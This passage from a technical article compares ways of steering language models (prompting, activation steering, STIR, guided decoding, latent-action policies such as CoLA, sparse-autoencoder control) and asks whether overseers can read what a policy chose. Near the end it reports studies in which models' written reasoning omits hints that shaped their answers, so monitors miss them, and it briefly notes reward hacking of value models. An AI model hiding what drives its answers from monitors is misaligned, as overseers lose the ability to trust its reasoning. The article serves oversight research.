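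The baseline was also a single plain prompt. A prompt with worked examples, or one refined over several attempts, might have closed part of the gap. The comparison shows that training helps on these tasks, but not how well a skilled prompt writer could do.

### Activation steering on AxBench

The simplest way to make a steering vector is to collect texts with and without a trait, such as simple wording, and compare the model's internal vectors for the two sets:

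v = (average vector with the trait) − (average vector without it)

During generation, the *difference-in-means* method adds the vector α · v to the model's residual stream at each position, and α sets the strength of the steering.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this and other steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning. It used sets of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and tested how well each method could make two Gemma-2 models work a concept into replies to unrelated instructions. A language model wrote the prompts for the prompting baseline, and another scored each reply from 0 to 2 on use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a reply that scores zero on any of them gets zero overall.

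| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to internal vectors) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting improved greatly with the larger model, while the steering methods did not. Larger models follow instructions better, which helps prompting but not steering with a vector. In the multimodal experiments, the prompt baseline also improved with model size, and latent actions had a smaller lead over it. Both patterns are reasons to doubt that an advantage over prompting would carry over to much larger models, since all the models tested are small by 2026 standards.

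With every steering method, increasing the strength always made replies less relevant to the instruction. At earlier layers, very strong steering eventually also made replies use the target concept less.

Sparse autoencoders came last in the table. These networks learn, without labels, to break a model's internal vectors into many separate features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that Wu and colleagues underestimated the method. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to topics using the tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept the best matches and chose a strength for each feature separately. Steering then came close to AxBench's LoRA score, but prompting still did better. The features were already useful, but the earlier labels had often pointed to the wrong ones. Latent actions also come without labels, so anyone picking them by hand would face the same difficulty.

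Jørgensen and Hansen call this kind of steering "controlled damage" to the model and consider it less useful in production than in research. They also point out that prompting has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions.

### Where steering beats a prompt

More recent steering methods have come closer to matching prompting, and on some traits they have surpassed it. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains steering to imitate a prompt's effect inside the model. It beat prompting on two parts of AxBench, one for each model size. It did so because the replies expressed the concept more strongly, but the smaller model's replies also became noticeably less relevant.

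The method in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) beat every other steering baseline in all 12 test settings. It also beat prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion with all three models, though prompting did better on AxBench. Its best AxBench results required tuning for each concept separately, which added 0.14 to 0.19 points over sharing settings across concepts.

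How steering compares with prompting seems to depend heavily on the type of trait. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering scored 90.8 on personality traits and prompting Llama-3.1-8B scored 87.9. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. A vector can strengthen a tendency such as cheerfulness, but it is a poor way to supply everything a model needs to know about a particular person. Naming the person in a prompt brings up that knowledge directly.

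In role-playing, the latent-action system took the character from the request, as any prompted model would, and the policy only had to improve the delivery. The policy improved tone most. A steering vector for tone, added to the same prompt, might produce some of the same improvement. *Steer Like the LLM* reports that combining prompting with steering made models follow instructions more accurately than prompting alone, though some models became less coherent.

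Steering may also have side effects that AxBench does not measure. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) notes that AxBench checks for unwanted changes only in instruction following and fluency, and that other studies have found a trade-off between changing behaviour and keeping abilities. Jia and colleagues tested CoLA's mathematical ability after fine-tuning on new styles, so their evidence on side effects is better than AxBench's.

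### Choosing a vector during reasoning

A fixed vector pushes the model in the same direction at every token. That suits a trait like cheerfulness but not a long calculation, where the model may need to explore ideas at one point and check its work at another. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing LLM Reasoning via Discovery and Replay of Latent Actions*, therefore developed STIR, which chooses vectors as the model reasons. They also call these vectors latent actions, but obtain them very differently from the actions in CoLA's codebook.

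STIR first has the model attempt each training problem several times. An attempt earns 1 for a correct answer, minus a charge for length. At each paragraph break, the program splits the attempts into high-scoring and low-scoring groups and averages the internal vectors in each. The steering vector is the difference:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

This applies the same difference-in-means method to successful and unsuccessful reasoning at one point in a solution. The program stores v with μ₋ so it can detect similar unsuccessful reasoning later. It also stores μ₊ with an instruction to do nothing, which helps it avoid changing good reasoning.

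Many of the stored vectors are near-duplicates, so a selection step keeps a small library of useful and varied ones. When the model works on a new problem, STIR goes through these steps at each decision point:

1. It compares the model's current vector with the library and retrieves the closest entries.
2. It generates a few tokens under each of the best candidates and measures how much more probable the model finds them than its unsteered continuation.
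3. It combines this gain in confidence with the candidate's similarity and past success into one score.
4. If the best score is too low, it does nothing. Otherwise it adds the vector to the residual stream, with a strength that rises with the score up to a limit.

The preview measures confidence instead of correctness, so a vector that makes the model surer of a wrong answer can pass it.

Shi and colleagues tested STIR on four sets of mathematics problems and two of science questions. They compared it with Self-Discover, a prompting method that has the model plan its reasoning, and with SEAL, which uses a fixed steering vector. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. The last two columns show results for two settings of the same strength control.

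| Model | No steering | Self-Discover | SEAL | STIR, 0.75 | STIR, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 51.9 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 53.7 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 70.9 | 66.6 | 72.7 | 77.7 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.9 | 46.4 | 45.2 | 53.4 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.0 | 52.4 | 56.4 | 59.4 | 52.7 |

At a strength of 0.75, accuracy rose by 1.9 to 7.5 percentage points. The two DeepSeek models used 1 and 11 per cent fewer tokens, and the Qwen models used 35 and 22 per cent fewer. Choosing vectors took only 1.1 to 5.0 per cent of the tokens in the four mathematics tests where Shi and colleagues measured this overhead.

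The averages give small tests a lot of weight. Scores move in steps of 5 points on the two AIME competitions and 3.3 points on AMC, which suggests 20 and 30 problems respectively. If so, about 85 per cent of the 7.5-point gain comes from solving nine more problems. On MATH-500 the gains were between 1.0 and 2.8 points. The fixed vector scored higher than STIR there with both Qwen models (70.0 against 67.5, and 80.0 against 75.5).

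STIR is also sensitive to steering strength. Raising the setting from 0.75 to 1.0 left three of the four models less accurate than without steering, and settings above 1.5 tended to make the text incoherent. Choosing the right vector also mattered. Without the preview step, the larger DeepSeek model's MATH-500 score fell from 88.0 to 81.0, below its 85.2 without steering.

CoLA avoids the strength problem because its actions have no strength setting to tune. STIR's interventions can reach further, because it adds vectors at paragraph breaks, near the middle of the network, where they can influence later positions, while a CoLA action directly affects only one token. STIR also needs only a set of problems with checkable answers, while CoLA needs billions of tokens of text, but this limits STIR to tasks for which such problems exist.

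### Guided decoding

Guided decoding often relies on a *value model*, a network that estimates the reward a partial reply will eventually earn, as in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*. The program uses these estimates to reweight the language model's probabilities:

p′(x) = p(x) · exp(V(x)/β) / Z

Here V(x) is the estimated reward after token x, and Z rescales the results so they sum to 1. A small β gives the value model more weight, while a large β keeps the new probabilities closer to the original ones.

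This formula gives the distribution that maximises

average V − β · KL(p′ ‖ p)

at that step. The objective is the same trade-off as in reward training with a KL penalty, but guided decoding makes the trade while the model is writing and changes no weights.

In the earlier example, "The Nile is" continues with "long" (0.4), "about" (0.25) or "the" (0.35). If the reward is higher for text that gives the river's length, the value model might estimate 0.2 for "long", 0.9 for "about" and 0.3 for "the". The probability of "about" would then rise from 0.25 to 0.39 with β = 1, and to 0.89 with β = 0.2. The latent-action policy in that example could never raise it above 0.3, because neither action gave the word a higher probability than that.

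Guided decoding can reach any token the model gives some probability. It also lets the operator change β, or add the scores of two value models, without retraining. Reward training fixes a latent-action policy's goal and the strength of its preference.

The weak point is the value model. Estimating the final reward from half a sentence is hard, and a small β makes the program favour tokens whose value the network overestimates. This is the same form of reward hacking that occurs in best-of-n sampling. If the value model has to read each candidate token separately, scoring a vocabulary of 128,000 also takes far too long, so the program has to score only the few most likely tokens.

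A codebook could make guided decoding easier, because the value model would score 64 actions instead:

π′(a) = π(a) · exp(Q(a)/β) / Z

where Q(a) is the estimated reward after action a. Jia and colleagues trained a suitable network for their tree search, MCTS-Q, and their 2025 result is still the nearest test of the idea: the estimates improved CoLA's search but not Llama's. They were not cheap, since the network was itself the size of Llama-3.1-8B. Reweighting the actions directly would be a simpler experiment, and nobody appears to have published it.

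### What latent actions cost

A latent-action system uses most of its compute before reward training begins. The table gives the figures for the two systems described in the most detail.

| | CoLA | Multimodal system |
|---|---|---|
| Text for learning the actions | 200 billion tokens | About 1 billion tokens with images, at most 1.1 billion without |
| Text for the first policy | 100 billion of the same tokens | The same text |
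| Hardware for learning actions | 32 A100 GPUs, two weeks for each of two stages | One machine with 4 A100 GPUs |
| Extra weights when generating | About 2 billion | Eight transformer layers and a small merge module |
| Time to generate replies | Slightly longer | 1.13 times |
| Time to update the policy | Not given as a number | 0.86 times |
| Time for a full reward-training step | Not given as a number | 1.08 times |

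CoLA's two stages together used about 21,500 GPU-hours. Jia and colleagues estimate more than ten weeks for training on their full collection of 1.1 trillion tokens.

The multimodal system learned its actions from about a hundredth as much text as CoLA did. Its good results suggest that a codebook may need far less training than CoLA's received, at least for conversation. Nobody has tested how less training would change CoLA's results on mathematics or long tasks.

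CoLA's extra 2 billion weights take up about 4 gigabytes of memory at the usual 16 bits per weight. A bigger practical obstacle is that CoLA did not work with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models quickly, either for ordinary use or for generating replies during reward training. Timing both systems on the same slower software therefore understates the speed difference for anyone who could otherwise use vLLM. STIR does run on vLLM.

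The other methods require much less setup. Wu and colleagues used 144 examples for each AxBench concept, at less than $0.00006 per example, so the data for one steering vector cost under a cent. A prompt needs no training, though the model has to process its tokens with every request. Guided decoding needs a value model for each new reward, and that model then runs alongside the language model for every reply.

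The compute CoLA needs up front would matter less if many tasks shared one world model. Each new task would then need only reward training for the policy, which Jia and colleagues ran on eight GPUs. Tasks that require fine-tuning the world model in different ways cannot share one.

### The missing comparisons

No published experiment appears to compare a latent-action policy with activation steering or guided decoding. Jia and colleagues tested CoLA only against token-level versions of Llama. *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* also includes a plain prompt and ordinary fine-tuning as baselines. Shi and colleagues compared STIR with prompting and a fixed vector, but not with CoLA or any model trained on the same rewards.

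Scores from separate papers cannot replace a direct comparison. STIR's lowest MATH-500 score at a steering strength of 0.75 is 67.5, and CoLA's score without search is 42.4. But the model that scored 67.5 with STIR had already scored 65.8 without steering, so the difference between 67.5 and 42.4 is almost no evidence about which method works better.

CoLA's four writing styles could be used to test these methods as well as LoRA, because the example replies and reward models already exist. For each style, researchers could compute a steering vector from the example replies, train a value model on the reward models' scores, and have a language model write a prompt. The prompts and vectors would take an afternoon to prepare.

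### Which method suits whom

People who use a model through a website or a paid service can usually only prompt it. On current evidence, prompting is also the best first choice for most people who run their own models. It works particularly well for topics, named characters and anything else that a sentence can describe.

Activation steering suits someone who runs an open model and wants to strengthen a general tendency, such as warmth or caution, especially if the model drifts from a written instruction. The user needs a few dozen examples and time to tune the steering strength. STIR extends this to reasoning tasks with checkable answers, where shorter solutions may matter as much as the extra accuracy.

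Guided decoding is the better choice for an operator whose goals change often or who wants to adjust how strongly a preference applies to each request. It requires a value model that scores unfinished text accurately. An operator without one can instead generate several complete replies and keep the best.

A latent-action policy best suits a group that already has a converted model, a stable reward that is hard to put into words, and several tasks that can share one world model. It may also help where a search has to score every option. A group starting from an ordinary model would do better to try a prompt and a LoRA adapter on its own task first, since both need far less compute than the month of training on 32 GPUs that CoLA went through before it received any reward.

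## Can a person read what the policy chose?

When an ordinary language model opens every reply with "As a researcher", the cause could be anywhere in its billions of weights. In CoLA, the policy picks one of 64 actions at each token, so there is at least a record of its choices. An operator can store the sequence for a 300-token reply in 225 bytes, force a different action to see its effect, or restore an earlier policy without changing the world model. Reward training changes only the policy, so the operator also knows to look there for the changes it made.

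Nobody decided what the 64 actions mean. A person can read a prompt because it is already in words, but can't interpret a log of actions such as "23, 8, 41" until someone works out what the numbers stand for.

### What the log adds to the text

CoLA's log cannot reveal a hidden plan, because CoLA carries only the text from one token to the next. Anyone with the reply and the model's weights can work out which actions would have produced each token, so the log adds only which of these equivalent actions the policy picked.

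The policy's probabilities are more useful. An operator can run the merge module for all 64 actions to find the token each would produce, and so translate "action 23, 60 per cent" into "'long', 60 per cent". Comparing these probabilities before and after reward training would show where in a reply the reward had changed the policy most. But an operator who kept Llama's original weights could make the same comparison with token probabilities, which need no translation.

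### Four word clouds

Jia and colleagues looked for meaning in the actions by collecting the words that CoLA generated under each one. They published word clouds for four of the 64:

- Action 1 produced many programming terms, such as "java", "python" and "ruby".
- Action 2 produced words about time, along with some names of people and places.
- Action 3 produced words such as "long" and "major".
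- Action 4 produced "give", "giving" and "offering", and also "guide" and "guidance".

The researchers conclude that the actions have some meaning beyond individual tokens, but that most only group similar words. Four examples are too few to show how many of the other 60 actions are as coherent, and even action 2 mixes dates with names.

The clouds may also depend more on where the policy uses an action than on what the action does. If the policy picks action 1 mainly in passages about software, programming terms will fill its cloud even if other actions would have produced them too.

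Even if each action matched a clear group of words, a reader might not be able to tell what a sequence of actions is for. If action 3 covered adjectives that express a judgement, it might produce "safe" in a reply about one medicine and "dangerous" in a reply about another. Two replies could then have the same log and give opposite advice. A reader also could not detect an aim such as flattering the user from any single entry, because it shows only over many tokens.

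The multimodal system's 128 actions also "lack interpretability", a limitation acknowledged in *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions*. The paper does not establish which concepts the actions capture or how they relate to behaviour that people would recognise.

Actions that last longer should be easier to name. Kobayashi and colleagues could recover the current subgoal from the residual stream about half the time. STIR logs its choices at paragraph breaks instead of at every token.

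### Starting from actions with labels

Another approach is to build the policy on a list of actions that already have descriptions. Sparse autoencoders provide such a list. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites a model's internal vector x as a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs x from z:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here f is a simple function that sets small values to zero. In its basic form, training minimises

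‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises large values in z, so that only a few entries are active at once. Each entry is a *feature* with its own direction in the model's internal space, given by a column of W_dec. Researchers usually label a feature by giving a language model the passages that activate the feature most and having it describe what they share.

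Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *Control Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to choose among these features. Their main model was Gemma 2 2B, with ready-made autoencoders of about 16,000 features for each layer. The method, CRL, fits the standard description of a reinforcement learning task:

- The *state* is the residual stream vector at one layer for the current token.
- The *action* is one feature. The program adds that feature's direction to the vector, x + c·d, where d is the direction and c a fixed strength.
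- The *transition* is the rest of the model's computation, which produces the next token. The program always takes the most probable one.
- The *reward* depends on the task. A correct answer usually earns 1 and a wrong one 0.

The policy is a small two-layer network, and Gemma's weights never change. Cho and colleagues let the policy pick only from a small starting set of features and from those already active in the same reply, so that it doesn't keep choosing the same few features. Training takes between half an hour and five and a half hours per task on one A100 GPU, and generation becomes 8 to 9 per cent slower. CRL therefore takes far less compute to train than CoLA, though it depends on autoencoders that another team had already trained.

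### How well CRL controls the model

The table gives averages over three training runs. BBQ tests whether a model relies on stereotypes, and the passages for its ambiguous questions do not contain the answer. HarmBench consists of harmful requests that the model should refuse. XSTest tests whether the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Task | Layer | Gemma alone | With CRL | Gain |
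|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 24 | 52.06 | 55.37 | +3.31 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | 25 | 30.30 | 30.49 | +0.19 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | 5 | 60.17 | 65.86 | +5.69 |
| BBQ, unambiguous | 5 | 84.38 | 84.85 | +0.47 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 8 | 3.78 | 4.00 | +0.22 |
| GSM8K | 20 | 54.62 | 55.65 | +1.03 |
| HarmBench | 21 | 41.46 | 49.12 | +7.66 |
| XSTest | 12 | 86.35 | 87.62 | +1.27 |

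Two of the three largest gains have simpler explanations. On MMLU, Gemma often replied with an asterisk or a blank instead of A, B, C or D. In a single matched run, restricting the output to those four letters raised the score from 51.5 to 55.19 without any steering, while CRL reached 55.55. On HarmBench, the same classifier supplied the rewards and scored the final test. Amplifying the feature that was already most active scored 48.03, so the trained policy added only about a point.

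The gain on ambiguous BBQ questions is better evidence that the policy learned something. Using random features gave a score of 58.36 and using the most active feature gave 59.94, both slightly below Gemma alone. CRL's score varied by about 3 points between runs.

Keeping the log simple also meant a lower score on HarmBench. A version of CRL that steered several layers at once scored 87.14, 38 points more than the single-layer version. Cho and colleagues kept the single-layer version as their main method because it lets them attribute each change in the output to one feature.

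Even a log of the policy's choices is long on some tasks. On HarmBench, the choices were about as varied as picking among 19 features with equal probability. On GSM8K, where a solution can run to 1,024 tokens, they were about as varied as picking among 800. Both figures assume that the published entropies use natural logarithms.

### When the label and the effect disagree

Cho and colleagues found that feature labels had "limited predictive value", so the description that CRL's log gives for every choice may not make it much easier to read than CoLA's.

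Policies trained at layers 10 and 20 were compared on the same arithmetic problems. In one problem about speed, a feature labelled as emotional relationships led to the correct step, multiplying 3 miles per hour by 2, while a feature labelled as claims and benefits led the model to divide instead. A feature labelled as code formatting helped Gemma keep count of passengers on a bus but led to a wrong answer on a problem about toys.

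The GSM8K counts show the same mismatch. A feature labelled "mathematical expressions or equations" coincided with 1 corrected answer and 10 new errors. Another feature, whose label differs mainly in mentioning functions and inequalities, coincided with 11 corrections and 5 new errors. A feature for the word "vice" coincided with 11 corrections and 4 new errors. A reader could have predicted little of this from the labels. The counts don't establish which feature changed an answer, because the policy picks a feature at every token.

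The usual labels describe what activates a feature, which may differ from what the feature does when amplified. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured the two separately in Gemma 2 models and found that few features scored highly on both. Features in the first half of the network mostly detected patterns in the input, while those in the last third mostly promoted particular output tokens. An early feature that responded to the word "primary" had no useful effect on the text. At high strength it made the model repeat "school", as if finishing the phrase "primary school".

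On AxBench, selecting features by their effect on the output raised the 9-billion-parameter model's steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20. CRL's best-supported gain, on BBQ, came at layer 5 of 26, where a feature's label is least likely to describe its effect on the output.

CoLA's word clouds have an advantage here because they come from the model's output. But the effect of steering can also vary. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B labelled "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, the model gave such disclaimers in 87.5 per cent of replies to questions about its identity. Strongly amplifying the feature eliminated them, and at a moderate strength some replies sounded like a contemplative philosopher. CoLA's actions have no strength setting, so they avoid this particular problem, but the same action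 can still have different effects in different passages.

### What labels can reveal in bulk

Labels may be more informative about large groups of features than about single choices. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to adjust many features at each token in a frozen Gemma 2 model. They trained it on pairs of replies from a preference dataset, with one reply in each pair ranked above the other. A language model then sorted the features by their labels into groups, including one for style, such as punctuation and lists, and one for "alignment", such as honesty and safety.

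Ferrao and colleagues switched off the network's control over the style features and the alignment features separately, and measured how much worse it fitted the preference data. For the smaller model, the loss rose from 2.58 to 5.12 without the style features but only to 2.63 without the alignment features. For the larger model, it rose from 2.46 to 3.21 and 2.67, respectively. The network had therefore learned to fit the preference data mainly through presentation. An overseer would want this kind of finding, which came from intervening on the features and used the labels only to sort them.

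This result is weaker evidence about ordinary preference training, because the steered models wrote very badly. In a general test of reply quality, steering cut the larger model's win rate from 34.71 to 0.20 per cent. The model's GSM8K score fell from 75.73 to zero even though its weights were frozen. Ordinary preference training raised that score slightly. Retraining without the style features raised the win rate only to 5.57 per cent.

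CRL also shows that a record can be useful without labels. Cho and colleagues trained a second network, the critic, to estimate the eventual reward. On HarmBench, the critic's estimates separated successful replies from unsuccessful ones, so they suspected the policy was choosing from too few features. Letting it choose from more features raised the HarmBench score by an average of 4.2 points over three runs. The same change did not help on MMLU or XSTest, where they had attributed the problem to the critic.

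An operator can replace a policy in seconds but still has to test the new one on tasks it was not trained for. Applying the policy trained on MMLU to GSM8K lowered accuracy by 10.3 points, while applying the GSM8K policy to MMLU made almost no difference.

### Compared with written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can read that reasoning for signs of trouble. This practice is called *chain-of-thought monitoring*, and *The Answer Is Not the Argument (2026)* describes it as one proposed part of overseeing AI systems. How well it works depends on how capable the second model is and on whether the important information shapes the reasoning or only the final answer.

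Written reasoning can omit what influenced the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say (2026)* gave open-weight models questions with misleading hints. In 11.8 per cent of the cases where the hint influenced the answer, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned it. When the reasoning did mention the hint, a monitor that read only the answer would have missed this 55.4 per cent of the time.

Even so, the models acknowledged the hint somewhere, in plain words, in about 88 per cent of cases. No comparable figure exists for latent actions. CoLA's log of actions would not obviously help with the other 12 per cent, since none of its actions is known to mean "follow the hint".

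A latent-action model still writes text and can write out its reasoning, so a person can have both the written reasoning and a record of the latent actions. More is lost to the reader when hidden codes replace the written reasoning. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents? (2026)* tries to limit this loss by training a decoder to turn discrete reasoning codes back into sentences. The decoded steps follow the right mathematical logic, but some contain the wrong name, or "miles" where the problem has "meters". The paper treats these slips as trivial, but for an overseer they are a warning that a fluent translation can include details that were not in the codes.

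### Testing what an action means

Whether an action deserves its label is a question about cause and effect, so the test has to force the action and observe the result. Take the label "programming terms" for CoLA's action 1. Forcing it after "The Nile is" should not produce "python", because no programming term fits there. A fair test needs passages with several sensible continuations, such as "This term the students are learning", which could continue with "Python" or "Spanish". It could then proceed as follows:

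1. Write the label using one set of passages, and predict the action's effect on a second set before running anything.
2. In each new passage, force action 1 once. Then start again and force a different action that the policy considered about equally likely.
3. Let the policy finish both versions. Give them in random order to a judge who has the label and must pick the one that began with action 1.
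4. Forbid action 1 and check whether programming terms become rarer.

Matching the control action's probability matters because an unlikely action may disrupt the text regardless of its meaning. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used a similar control. When they suppressed three features together, 7 of 72 replies filled up with placeholder text, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they pushed the model equally far in random directions. Suppressing any one of the three had not impaired performance on ordinary tasks, so the fourth step should also forbid groups of actions that might substitute for one another.

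The judge's score needs a threshold. Someone guessing would get at least 60 of 100 pairs right about 3 per cent of the time, so with a threshold of 60, about two of 64 meaningless labels would pass. Repeating the test on fresh passages would remove most of those that passed.

Side effects need measuring as well. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects (2026)* measures whether a feature pushes the output in a consistent direction across contexts and how much else it changes. Both measures would suit latent actions. If an action reliably adds programming terms but also makes answers less accurate, its label would need to mention both effects.

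Testing the purpose of a whole sequence is harder. One way is to replay the actions from one reply after a different prompt. Robotics researchers already do this with single actions. *LAPT-Scale (2026)* applied latent actions from one video to another, and in its three published examples the movement changed while the scene stayed largely the same. If a sequence of CoLA's actions encoded a plan such as "name the river, then give its length", replaying it after a question about mountains should produce a name and a height. CoLA's one-token actions would probably produce nonsense instead, which would confirm that the plan lies in how the policy responds to the text.

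No such test of CoLA appears to have been published, although its weights are public and checking the first token would take little compute. For 1,000 passages, the base model would run 1,000 times and the much smaller merge module 64,000 times.
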